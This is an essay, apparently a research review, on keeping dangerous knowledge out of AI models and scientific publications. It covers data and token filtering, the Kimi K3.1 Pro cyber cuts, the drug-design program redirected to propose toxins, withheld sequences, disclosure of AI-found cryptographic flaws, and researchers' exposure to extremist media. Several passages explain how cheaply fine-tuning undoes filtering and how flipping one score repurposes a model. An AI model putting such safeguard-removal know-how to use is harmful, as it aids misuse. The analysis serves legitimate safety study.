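Then the team fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins it had withheld. Matching an unfiltered model of the same size took about $1 of computing at 150 million parameters, about $15 at 650 million, and between $47 and $79 at 3 billion. A 20-fold increase in size therefore raised the cost at least 30-fold. Larger models learned faster during fine-tuning, but they started further behind their unfiltered counterparts.

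Three sizes are too few to tell whether that trend would continue, in which case repairing a very large model might become expensive. Even at 3 billion parameters, the repair took less than half a percent of the computing used for the original training, by the usual rule of thumb. A laboratory that could afford to train such a model could afford to repair one, and so could most graduate students.

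The price covers only computing, but viral protein sequences are mostly public, so an attacker would spend little on finding them. Data is therefore unlikely to be the bottleneck O'Brien hoped for here. The team concludes that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data.

Widening the filter brought diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, filtering out all viral proteins and their relatives removed 42 times as many sequences as filtering out only those from human-infecting viruses, but increased the damage to viral performance by a factor of 1.6. The damage stayed mostly within the removed families, which is encouraging for developers who want to limit the effect to those families, but less so for those who hope it will extend to others.

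These results have weaknesses. The team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some differences between sizes could be luck. One virus family, which the unfiltered models predicted best, accounted for about three quarters of the largest model's drop in performance at filling in viral proteins. Being able to predict a mutation's effect also falls short of being able to design a pathogen.

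### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, has removed dangerous material from the training of a model in public use, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It launched the model in October 2026 and published the weights in November. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from the reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and error. It kept general coding, and said it did not want to release weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

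Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts by testing how well its models could exploit real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released model solved 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

The effect of the cuts looks large or small depending on the comparison. They doubled the model's failures, from 9.5% of tasks to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the uncut version's 57-point improvement over K3. Even with less hacking practice, the model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

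Kimi may also be a poor test of pretraining filters. Constantin describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training on top, and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, also infers that the two share a base and differ mainly in what came after pretraining. If so, the base had already been trained on whatever K3's corpus contained about attacks, and the 9.5 points measure only the effect of leaving hacking out of the later stages. Filtering from the start of pretraining might have had a larger effect.

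The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested the released model on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model matched Anthropic's Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, on three new ranges. No open-weight model had reached that level before, though neither model completed the hardest range. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months at such tasks, and it now finds that the gap is broadly unchanged. If Moonshot's cuts slowed the spread of hacking ability, the delay is too small to see in that estimate.

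### Why general skill refills the gap

Breaking into a program mostly takes skills that any good programmer needs. The attacker reads unfamiliar code, works out what it will do with input its author didn't expect, tries something, and tries again if that fails. A model that has practised ordinary coding intensively has practised all of these skills. The attack and defence exercises at Aachen overlapped for much the same reason.

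Much of the biology in O'Brien's tests consists of laboratory findings, such as which mutations appeared in a particular experiment, and a model that hasn't read them can't easily work them out. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge of this kind, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for broad tendencies such as writing abusive text. Hacking doesn't depend on a small set of documents either, at least for a model that can program well. Casper and colleagues list separating attack skills from defence skills as an open problem.

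Even in biology, a user without the filtered data can recover part of what the model lost by training it on related material. Maiwald's team fine-tuned its largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only, which the filter would have allowed. The model's predictions for viral proteins improved enough to close 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model, and 33% of the gap on a separate set of viral tests. The unfiltered model also improved with the same data and stayed ahead, so the filter still made a difference.

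The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, which partly contradicts the common objection that a sufficiently capable model will infer whatever its developers left out. But those comparisons only measured which model was better when both had the same training. A developer worried about misuse cares about the absolute level of capability, and next year's filtered model may well surpass today's unfiltered one, as K3.1 Pro surpassed K3.

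### Is it worth the lost science?

In 2026 a member of Anthropic's safeguards staff explained publicly why the company had decided not to rely on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. Removing only the most specific information had made relatively little difference to what the models could do, and broader filtering had given mixed results. Going further would probably have meant removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry, and the company was not sure that the reduction in risk would outweigh the loss to legitimate research. It also expected models to depend less on what they had learned and more on what they could look up. Anthropic preferred classifiers that check conversations as they happen, which it can update when someone finds a way around them.

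A researcher who had worked on the 6.9-billion-parameter models replied that the explanation left out nearly everything needed to judge it. It gave no figures for how much dangerous and adjacent knowledge the models lost at each level of filtering. It also didn't describe the filter or say whether Anthropic had replaced the missing documents with safe ones from the same field. Replacement can matter a great deal, since adding extra ordinary biology had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge in the biology experiments. The researcher also suggested that perhaps only a fairly small number of scientists need the disputed knowledge, and that developers could give them a separate model with the missing text added back. Maiwald and colleagues mention that developers could also produce two versions by confining the knowledge to a part of the model that they can remove.

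Published results on filtering are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found one version of filtering ineffective when applied to gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They add that developers' reports often omit how much text a filter removed, so outsiders can't tell whether a failure came from a poor filter or from the approach itself.

Anthropic's published experiment supports the first part of its argument. With a filter narrow enough to spare chemistry and biology, the model kept two thirds of its margin over chance on the dangerous questions. The claim that a broad filter would remove too much scientific knowledge is plausible, but the only support for it is the company's word.

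The contrary evidence is also weaker than it looks. When O'Brien's team tested whether filtering had damaged the model's knowledge of harmless biology, it used high-school and college-level questions and left out virology and medical genetics because they overlapped with the dangerous subjects. That was a sensible way to keep the two measurements separate, but it meant the test didn't cover the fields where filtering was most likely to do harm, or the level at which a working virologist would notice. A filtered model could do well on the college-level questions and still be useless for vaccine research.

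To settle the question, someone would have to train models of several sizes on data screened by increasingly broad filters, then have specialists in the adjacent fields test each model on their own work, with and without search tools. O'Brien's experiment shows that the training is affordable for models of modest size, but the specialists' time might be harder to arrange.

Whether filtering is worthwhile may also depend on the developer. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor conversations and cut off users, so filtering adds less to its defences but is just as limiting for its scientific customers. The developer of an open-weight model has few other defences, because anyone who downloads the model can remove most other safeguards. But attackers can also freely fine-tune these models to teach them the missing material. By autumn 2026, one of the researchers behind the biology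 experiments was warning that their 2025 paper had been too optimistic, and that open-weight developers would also need a way to stop a model from learning the material later or using it when it appears in the prompt.

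## How much detail to keep

A filter that removes whole documents treats a virology paper with one dangerous paragraph the same as a manual that is dangerous throughout. People who write and teach about dangerous subjects usually leave out only the steps someone would need to cause harm. They still explain how the harm comes about, how to recognise it and how to treat or prevent it.

Each of the three fields has a version of this norm. Poison centre nurses learn what a toxin does to the body and what to tell the caller, but their work doesn't require them to know how to make the toxin. Extremism researchers publish their analysis of a video while the video stays behind a login, as at Jihadology. Security is a partial exception because its students practise real attacks, but its researchers still withhold the details of unfixed flaws.

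The case for withholding some details is that they are worth much more to an attacker than to a defender. But withholding them does much good only if they are hard to work out independently and defenders can manage without them. Two cases from toxicology show what happens when one of these conditions fails.

### A drug-design program that looked for poisons

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, uses machine learning to design medicines. Its software proposes new molecules and scores them, normally deducting points for predicted toxicity. In 2021 a Swiss government laboratory invited the company to speak at a conference about how people might misuse such software. To try it themselves, Fabio Urbina and the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, changed the scoring so that predicted toxicity counted in a molecule's favour. In under six hours the program proposed 40,000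 molecules that met their threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, and the software predicted that many of the new molecules would be more toxic than those.

Nobody made or tested the molecules. According to a 2026 review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such a program, but did not show that these particular structures are poisonous. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable, since the world already has enough chemical weapons. That is a good reason not to worry much about the 40,000 molecules, but a weaker answer to the point about redirection, because a safeguard gives little protection if anyone can reverse it by changing one score.

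Urbina, Ekins and two co-authors published the result in 2022 without the details of their method, which they made available only during the journal's review. Ekins recounts in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that the Swiss laboratory approved the text before submission, and that the editor and reviewers then cut more details beyond those the team had already removed. Publication took five months.

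These precautions probably achieved very little. The dangerous part was the idea of reversing the score, which takes one sentence to explain and was the point of the article. The software resembled open-source programs that anyone could download, and its training data came from a public database, so a competent team could have filled in the rest. The missing details may have stopped less skilled readers, but those readers would presumably also have had trouble making the chemicals. The authors conceded that erasing the molecules would not erase their knowledge of how to recreate them.

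Ekins reports that publication led to meetings with White House staff, chemical weapons inspectors and defence officials, a call from the FBI, and approaches from companies with business ideas. But Ekins also asks whether the work should have happened at all. Researchers already have the result by the time anyone redacts a manuscript, and Ekins recommends that they weigh the benefits and risks before they start.

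The authors wrote that the possibility of misuse "had never previously struck us". They knew vaguely that work with pathogens or toxic chemicals raised security concerns, but they worked on computers and assumed those concerns were for other people. Nobody had trained them to think about misuse, and machine-learning research did not require it.

### The missing gene sequence

In 2013, researchers at California's public health department reported a new botulinum toxin from a case of infant botulism. It appeared to be the first new type in about four decades. Botulinum toxins are the most poisonous substances known, and doctors treat botulism with antitoxins, antibodies that neutralise the toxin. In mice, neither the available antitoxins nor one held by the US Army worked against the new toxin. Since there seemed to be no treatment, the researchers kept the toxin's gene sequence out of public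 databases.

Defenders turned out to need that sequence. According to the 2018 review *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, analysis of the gene showed that the toxin was a hybrid of known types, and that the part which attaches to nerve cells closely resembled the same part of type A, for which an antitoxin already existed. A further study found that existing antitoxins did neutralise the new toxin, though 20 to more than 500 times less efficiently than they neutralise the standard toxins. Scientists renamed the toxin as a hybrid.

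So the researchers withheld the sequence because of an overstated claim, which the sequence itself would have given outsiders good reason to doubt. The alarm still had some basis. In *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060*, Fan, Barash and colleagues (2019) report that neutralising the toxin takes about 500 times as much of the standard horse-derived antitoxin as neutralising type A. They calculate that one vial would cover the levels found in one study of patients with foodborne botulism, but not the highest level on record. They also point to an experimental antibody treatment that should be at least ten times as potent against this toxin, and they made 21 new antibodies that could help to detect or treat it. Two members of the team had first reported the toxin, and its sequence was no longer secret when this paper appeared.

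The benefit of the delay is hard to judge. Nobody is known to have wanted the sequence for an attack, and attacks with botulinum toxin are so rare that the absence of one is almost no evidence that the delay helped. The harm is a little easier to see, because for a while fewer scientists could check an alarming claim. The California researchers might have done better to give the sequence at once to several laboratories that could test antitoxins. That would have limited who saw the detail while still letting defenders use it.

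### Telling the people who can fix it

Software researchers face this choice far more often than toxicologists do because they constantly find new flaws. They usually practice coordinated disclosure, telling the software's maker first and the public later, as under Project Zero's 90-day policy. The deadline gives the maker a reason to fix the flaw quickly, and the details are eventually published so that other researchers can learn from them.

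Publishing a software flaw pushes its maker to fix it sooner, but it also helps attackers. Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and other economists measured both effects in the 2000s. Once a flaw was public, the chance that its maker would release a fix at any given moment rose about two and a half times. In a separate study, flaws that were both public and fixed drew more attacks on average than flaws that were secret or still had no fix. One likely reason is that a fix shows attackers where to look, while many users are slow to install it.

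These studies concern the announcement of a flaw. They don't isolate the effect of publishing exploit code, a working program that takes advantage of the flaw. Researchers argue about that detail most. Exploit code saves an unskilled attacker a lot of work, but it also lets an administrator check whether a repair worked. The evidence is also old. Current models can exploit many real flaws themselves, so withholding the code probably protects people for less time than it did twenty years ago.

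### Flaws in the mathematics

Coordinated disclosure assumes that someone can issue a repair. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a harder case in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). Tests of unreleased models had independently led researchers at each company to flaws in cryptographic methods the internet relies on. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so no single company can fix them with an update, and everyone who relies on the affected methods has to switch to different ones.

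The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. A rival might get some idea from the dates of how hard the weaknesses were to find. The US already has replacement standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to withstand future quantum computers. The companies had expected to take several years to adopt them, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

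This looks like a good case for withholding, because defenders can switch to the new standards without knowing how the attacks work. But the companies and the government also withheld which methods are affected, and that did harm. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes increasingly dire speculation filling "an information vacuum". People online feared that the most widely used kinds of encryption were already broken, or that banks were days or weeks from exposure. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. The joint statement that there was no immediate threat came only after that week.

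Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes two attacks in detail. One significantly weakens a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and the other works on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use. On November 30 the company also published findings about the mathematics behind some of the new standards. An attack on these would need a quantum computer far more powerful than any that exists.

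A sensible rule is to publish an attack when nobody depends on the method it breaks, and to withhold it when many people do. But when a company that normally publishes its attacks goes quiet about one, people learn that this one matters.

The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure when people need time to assess a discovery and protect themselves. But *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) distinguishes this from slowing the research. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed. No one can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories, so a pause by cautious researchers would not stop others.

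The argument against stopping research is strong, even though Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which cite the article in their statement, want to continue their own research. It also implies that the results will not stay secret. If other laboratories will find the same weaknesses within a year or two, withholding the details delays others by that long, and the usefulness of the delay depends on what people get done in the meantime.

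### Noticing that there is something to withhold

Norms about detail don't help scientists who don't see that a result is dangerous, and the drug designers' failure to see this seems to be common. Millett, Dando and Shang (2024), in *Biological security education needs constant and systematic promotion*, report that awareness of dual-use problems remains low among life scientists and that efforts to teach it have been fragmented. Opatowski (2025), in *Biorisk Governance*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute, finds a "prevailing lack of awareness" of how others could exploit research for hostile purposes. Both works argue for more education and so can be expected to stress the gap, but the Urbina episode fits their description well.

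The evidence on how to close the gap is mostly teachers' impressions. At a National Research Council workshop in Warsaw, people who had taught the subject said that real cases, and invented scenarios that students could imagine facing, had held the attention of at least some classes. The history of state weapons programmes and the scientists who worked in them had also held students' attention, provided that the teacher explained why it concerned them. Fewer students cared about laws and regulations. Participants were interested in more structured assessments, which suggests they knew that these impressions were weak evidence.

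Even a course that raised awareness might not change what scientists do. The Urbina team had some awareness before 2021 and had already worked on Ebola and on toxins that attack the nervous system, but this didn't change their behaviour. In the council's earlier survey, only a small minority of life scientists said they had changed their behaviour, and nobody checked whether they had.

Acknowledging a risk is also easier than deciding what to do about it. *HybridMolGen* (2026) describes another program that designs drug molecules. Its developers recognise that the method could produce toxic compounds, and they have made toxicity filters compulsory. They also promise to release the trained model with safety constraints, in a form that runs on modest hardware. Urbina's team had given misuse less thought before the invitation from Switzerland. Whether these measures make misuse harder depends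 on how easily a user could remove the constraints. A toxicity predictor can also be misused, as Urbina's team showed when they set their program to reward predicted toxicity instead of penalising it.

A better test of a course would measure what researchers do. Examiners could give a project plan to some researchers before the course and to others months after it. The plan would contain a realistic but unmarked misuse problem, and examiners would count how many researchers raised it unprompted. This would still be a simulation, but we would learn more from it than from a questionnaire on whether researchers had heard of dual-use research.

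### Redacting a model's reading

A developer can make the same kind of cut inside a training document. Suppose a 1,000-token article is harmless except for 20 tokens that the developer doesn't want the model to learn from. A document filter has to keep or drop the whole article, while token-level filtering blocks just those 20 tokens.

Small fragments are worth this trouble because models learn from them. Rathi and Radford (2026) recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from English training documents, a few of which quoted a French sentence or two. A filter for French documents would have missed those quotations.

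Rathi and Radford tested two methods. In the first, the model still reads the flagged tokens but gets no training in predicting them. The training total, normally the sum of every token's −log p penalty, becomes

m₁(−log p₁) + m₂(−log p₂) + m₃(−log p₃) + …

where m is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other. The model can therefore use the flagged words as context for the rest of the sentence, and may learn something about them that way. The second method closes that gap by also replacing each flagged token with a blank marker, much like the black bars in a declassified file. The price is that the surrounding text makes less sense.

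The researchers could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They wanted a model that knew as little medicine as possible but still knew biology. This is a fair imitation of the real problem because the two subjects overlap so much.

To identify medical tokens, Rathi and Radford began with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They used a language model to pick out the features that concerned medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it stood next to a medical token and activated at least one. The second rule captures whole phrases, so that filtering removes "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". This method was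 too slow for an entire corpus, so they used its results to train a small classifier. The classifier reads text in both directions, because whether "virus" is a medical or a computing term depends on the words on either side of it.

They then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. To compare the two kinds of filter fairly, they trained 521-million-parameter models at many thresholds, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering consistently did less damage to the models' ability in biology.

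In the largest models, filtering reduced scores on two medical exams to about the level of guessing. Token filtering slightly reduced biology scores and had no visible effect on other subjects. A token-filtered model answered people's ordinary health questions correctly at most a tenth as often as an unfiltered model. One filtered model answered that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

### What the 7,000 means

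Rathi and Radford express the effect of filtering as a "compute slowdown". They measure how well a filtered model predicts medical text, then estimate how much computing an unfiltered model would have needed to do equally well. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000 times when they blanked out tokens and about 30 times when they removed whole documents. Both figures grew with model size.

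The slowdown is clearly very large, but the exact figure of 7,000 is uncertain because it depends on extending a trend line. The computing needed to train models this way rises roughly with the square of their size, so the largest model took about 900 times as much as the smallest. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore implies an unfiltered model smaller than any in the study.

An attacker who wanted to restore the medical knowledge would fine-tune the finished model on medical text, so the 7,000-fold increase in pretraining compute doesn't measure the attacker's effort either. In that test, restoring a token-blanked model of 1.8 billion parameters took about 13 times as much text as restoring a model that had learned medicine and then gone through "unlearning", a later stage of training meant to scramble what it knew. Restoring a model filtered by document took about 1.5 times as much. But as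 models grew, the text needed to undo the filtering shrank as a share of their original training data.

After being trained to refuse medical questions and answer others, the token-blanked model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the others. This surprised the researchers, who had expected that a model that knows nothing about a subject might be hard to train to refuse questions about it. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think that the token-filtered models learn to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That is enough for refusing the whole subject, but these models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily have them refuse one and discuss the other.

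### When the labels are wrong

An editor redacting a paper can ask an expert about a doubtful sentence, but a classifier that goes through billions of tokens will make mistakes. Even Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels about 11% of the time. When they switched some labels at random to test the effect of such errors, filtering became much less effective, and the first few extra errors did the most harm.

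They found a partial remedy in lowering the classifier's threshold until it removes nearly all the medical text, along with a lot of other text. A large enough model can still learn the harmless material from what remains, but almost no medical text is left to learn from. This takes more computing, and the more aggressive filters made models somewhat worse at everything. The largest model tested had 521 million parameters, so the claim that scale makes up for bad labels is an extrapolation when applied to the models companies sell.

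Labeling whole sentences or documents was less of a problem than random labeling errors. Classifiers trained on these rougher labels were only slightly worse at picking out single tokens than classifiers trained on token labels. This is encouraging for dangerous subjects, where few experts have time to label text word by word.

Still, this experiment does not test the norm that toxicologists follow, because Rathi and Radford removed medicine wherever it appeared, including how diseases work and how to treat them, which a toxicology teacher would keep. To copy the norm, a classifier would have to separate explanations from instructions within the dangerous subject. The two often share a vocabulary and sometimes a sentence, so the classifier would probably make more mistakes, and mistakes badly weaken filtering. Rathi and Radford also consider dual-use information hard to filter correctly,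 because what matters is how the model uses it. To settle whether the norm works for AI models, researchers could train one model on the explanations without the procedures and another on both, then compare how much each helps defenders and attackers.

### Harmless pieces

Redaction works piece by piece, but pieces that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. American rules on state secrets address this problem by allowing officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal something that none reveals alone. Journal editors can do little of this kind, because each sees one paper at a time. A token filter uses even less context, only a word and its neighbours, while the model learns from the entire corpus.

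The drug-design program, for example, learned from ordinary drug-like molecules and from toxicity measurements that companies use to keep medicines safe. Its training data did not include the nerve agents it later proposed, so an inspector checking each item for chemical weapons would have approved the data.

Language models may learn in similar ways. Rathi and Radford's classifier looks for text that contains medical knowledge, but a developer wants to remove text that improves the dangerous ability. Some passages can make a model better at a subject without mentioning it, and the classifier would let them through. The researchers suggest measuring each passage's influence on the ability directly, though they did not try it. They also warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses or from what it finds with a search tool, in which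 case the benefit of filtering could shrink again at large scale.

Apparently nobody had published the cryptographic weaknesses that the unreleased models helped to find, so there was no passage for a filter to remove. Anthropic and OpenAI would presumably have had to filter out a good deal of mathematics to prevent the discoveries. They are instead strengthening the safeguards around their finished models, including models that only their own staff can use.

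## How much exposure is too much

One extremism researcher in her twenties told VOX-Pol's interviewers that she had watched about 1,000 Islamic State execution videos, often pausing and rewinding to transcribe them. Another had watched and analysed every video the group produced. People in this job have to consider how much they can watch before it harms them. A developer who keeps some harmful text in a pretraining mixture also has to decide how much to include, though the possible harm is of a different kind.

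### What extremism researchers report

For its REASSURE project, VOX-Pol interviewed 39 researchers at universities and think tanks in nine Western countries in 2020. About a third reported no harm beyond that of any job. Of the rest, nine had received death threats from extremists, and some had faced harassment campaigns. The material itself also caused harm. *Catch 22*, a later article by Whittaker, Pearson and colleagues based on the same interviews, lists intrusive thoughts, hallucinations, depressed moods and emotional numbness. Some researchers had watched execution videos late at night or while doing household chores. Harassment also damaged careers, because researchers who withdrew from public view lost the publicity that universities reward.

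Almost half of the interviewees knew nothing about these risks when they started. Only four of their institutions offered relevant formal training, and more than half of the interviewees turned to fellow researchers for help. Most did not need approval from an ethics committee. Some wanted their institutions to do more for their welfare, but feared that a committee would stop the research if it looked closely at the risks.

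These interviews are good evidence of the kinds of harm that occur, but poor evidence of how common they are. The team started with researchers it knew and asked each for more names, so it could not reach isolated people, who may have the least support. It was also unlikely to find many who had given up the work. Even in a random sample of 39, if two thirds reported harm, the true share could be anywhere from about half to four fifths.

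Lakomy and Bożek came closer to measuring frequency in *Understanding the Trauma-Related Effects of Terrorist Propaganda on Researchers* (2023). They emailed an anonymous survey to randomly selected academics who had published on terrorism since 2015, and 95 completed it. About 14% said that extremist material always or often traumatised them, 42% said sometimes, 24% rarely and 20% never. About 72% had dreamt about the material at least once, and about 83% said their employer had never provided training or support for studying it.

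"Traumatised" was the respondents' own description, not a diagnosis. Nearly four fifths had at some point had trouble sleeping, but many academics in unrelated fields presumably have too, and the study had no comparison group.

The survey also contains a rough measure of dose. Of the 26 people who had seen more than 10,000 pieces of propaganda, seven (27%) said it always or often traumatised them, compared with six (9%) of the other 69. Lakomy and Bożek suggest that the effects accumulate. That is plausible, but people who have seen that much have usually been in the field longer, which gives other problems time to develop. The comparison could also understate the effect, since people who found the work unbearable would have left before they reached 10,000.

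### An experiment with two differences

Lakomy and Bożek also measured researchers' immediate reactions. Fifteen terrorism researchers looked at propaganda that included combat pictures, posters and, at the end, a video of dead fighters. Fifteen researchers with no experience of such material looked at ordinary content, such as pictures of household activities and a political speech, arranged in the same way. An eye-tracker recorded where they looked, and sensors on their fingers recorded skin conductance, which rises when emotional arousal makes people sweat.

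Both groups looked mostly at text, faces and the centre of the screen. When corpses appeared, the terrorism researchers spent more than 64% of the time looking at the faces of the dead. Their skin conductance also moved further from its starting level than the other group's. Readings in both groups settled after about three minutes, but at different levels. Lakomy and Bożek suggest that experienced researchers may feel in control while their bodies are still reacting, and so view more and more material.

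The experiment can't support that conclusion, because the groups differed both in experience and in what they watched. Suppose that being a terrorism researcher changes the reading by e, that watching propaganda changes it by c, and that the two effects simply add up. The difference between the groups is then

e + c

and nothing in the data separates the two. Perhaps years of exposure have made these researchers more reactive. It is also possible that anyone would react more to corpses than to housework, and that experience makes no difference or even dampens the response.

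Lakomy and Bożek did not show propaganda to newcomers because it might have harmed them, and an ethics committee would probably have refused. But they could have estimated e by showing the ordinary pictures to a third group, made up of terrorism researchers, at no risk to anyone. Skin conductance would still not have shown which emotion people felt, or whether it lasted until the next day.

### People who watch for a living

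*Vicarious Trauma via the Observation of Extremist Atrocities* is a rapid review of 34 articles on other work that involves similar material, from drone warfare to digital forensics. Exposure to traumatic images and events was linked to burnout, a wish to leave the job and secondary trauma, meaning symptoms of distress caused by witnessing others' suffering indirectly, for instance on video. The type of content, the individual and the organisation all seemed to matter.

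Many of the underlying studies are small. NCITE's *Psychological trauma and the observation of atrocities* (2023), a summary from an American counterterrorism research centre, describes workplaces with a "tough up or get out" culture, where talking about trauma was almost taboo. One study that NCITE recommends interviewed six members of British police teams that investigate child sexual abuse online. The six blamed their trauma mainly on excessive workloads and the stigma attached to mental health problems. If they were right, the harm depends only partly on the amount of disturbing material, and the same hours of video could do more damage in a badly run office.

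The better numbers come from content moderators, who review posts for online platforms. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. That response rate is much higher than most such surveys get, which makes it less likely that only the unhappiest moderators answered. Almost a quarter of respondents had moderate to severe psychological distress.

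Moderators who saw distressing content daily scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less often. On a secondary trauma scale that runs from 17 to 85, the differences were 8.7 and 8.9 points. Weekly or monthly exposure was hardly any worse than rare exposure, so the pattern looks more like a jump at daily exposure than the dose-response effect Spence and DeMarco describe.

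That step may not be real, since the margins of error are wide enough to fit a gradual slope too. Moderators also reported how often they saw content they found distressing, and someone who is already in a bad state will probably find more posts distressing. Some of the association could therefore come from moderators' mental state affecting how much exposure they reported.

Researchers also disagree about whether desensitisation is a harm. Whittaker and colleagues list it among the harms to extremism researchers. *When Testing AI Tests Us*, which applies lessons from content moderation to people who probe AI systems for harmful behaviour, describes it as an adaptation that seems to develop naturally. It also recommends that moderators stay emotionally responsive outside work. Both views could be right if numbness helps someone get through the working day but causes trouble at home.

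### Which precautions have been tested

Researchers commonly advise each other to mute the sound, blur the picture or turn it grey, take breaks, limit their hours and avoid working alone. Lakomy and Bożek recommend several of these steps, but their experiment tested none of them. Their list of promising personal strategies came from 14 survey respondents who were satisfied with how they coped and described what they did. Of the 61 respondents who deliberately used some strategy, more were dissatisfied with the results than satisfied.

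Of the ways to reduce harm to content moderators, altering the images has been tested most carefully. In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) had 309 people act as moderators and judge 32 images, most of them disturbing. They randomly assigned people to unmodified, blurred or greyscale images. Mood and anxiety worsened by about the same amount in all three groups. Neither blurring nor greyscale reduced the number of unwanted memories people had while reading science articles afterwards. In a second study, 365 people chose their own format, and those who chose blurred or greyscale images again ended up no calmer.

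Blurring might even backfire. People who saw blurred images said they tried hard to imagine the missing details. They also had about 1.4 times as many unwanted memories as people who saw the originals, though chance could explain that difference.

Participants saw only 32 images in a single session, which is very unlike months of moderation, and few of them had done the job. But an earlier trial with real moderators, summarised by Lewitzka and colleagues, was only slightly more encouraging. Showing images in grey for two weeks increased the moderators' positive feelings, blurring images for two weeks reduced them, and neither changed negative feelings. The moderators knew what had changed and may have expected it to help. Other experiments have found that people prefer being able to adjust the blur themselves. It seems reasonable to offer these tools to researchers who want them, but an employer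 shouldn't count them as protection.

The argument for muting videos is that sound carries much of their emotion. One of Lakomy and Bożek's respondents was troubled more by the cries and yelling than by the violence. That is a good reason to try muting, but one person's reaction doesn't show that it works.

What content moderators do during breaks may affect their stress. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study in which moderators looked at cute or awe-inspiring pictures during breaks, and the experienced moderators reported more stress.

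The best support for limiting hours is indirect. Lakomy and Bożek suggest that researchers view such material on only two to four days a week, and the moderators who did worst were those who saw it daily. But nobody assigned those moderators to different schedules, so the comparison can't show that a limit would help.

The shape of the dose curve also determines whether sharing the work helps. If harm rises in proportion to exposure, splitting 1,000 videos between two people gives each half the harm and leaves the total unchanged. If harm appears only above some level of exposure, splitting the videos could prevent most of it. If two people watch all 1,000 together, the total exposure doubles, and their company would have to reduce the harm to each of them considerably to make up for that.

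Some employers offer training or counselling instead. Savio and colleagues followed 311 moderators at TaskUs, a company that gave them paid time for regular sessions on coping with stress. Among the 131 who answered all three surveys, the average score for secondary trauma rose from 20.2 to 21.2 on a scale from 10 to 50, which could be due to chance. Burnout became slightly worse. The researchers, who all work for TaskUs, see the stable trauma scores as encouraging. But every moderator was offered the programme, so the study had no comparison group, and some of those missing from the last survey may have quit.

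At Spence and DeMarco's company, moderators who used the wellbeing service had less secondary trauma but no less general distress. An earlier survey had found no link with either. Moderators who worried about confidentiality were worse off on every measure, which may be an easier problem to fix. There is more research on related professions. *A Scoping Review of Vicarious Trauma Interventions for Service Providers* (Kim, Chesworth and colleagues, 2021) found 27 studies of programmes for people who help trauma survivors. But what works for counsellors may not work for moderators, who watch strangers die rather than listen to clients who may recover.

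### Distress and persuasion

Distress and persuasion need separate measurements. Someone can watch propaganda for years and have nightmares without coming to agree with any of it, and someone else could find it easy to watch because they have started to sympathise.

*What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?* (Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd, 2022) reviewed 53 studies of the general public. Only four were experiments, and these mostly tested a single exposure. On average, exposure increased support for political violence by 0.08 standard deviations, with a margin of error that includes zero. An effect this small means that a randomly chosen person from the exposed group would be more radical than one from the comparison group about 52% of the time.

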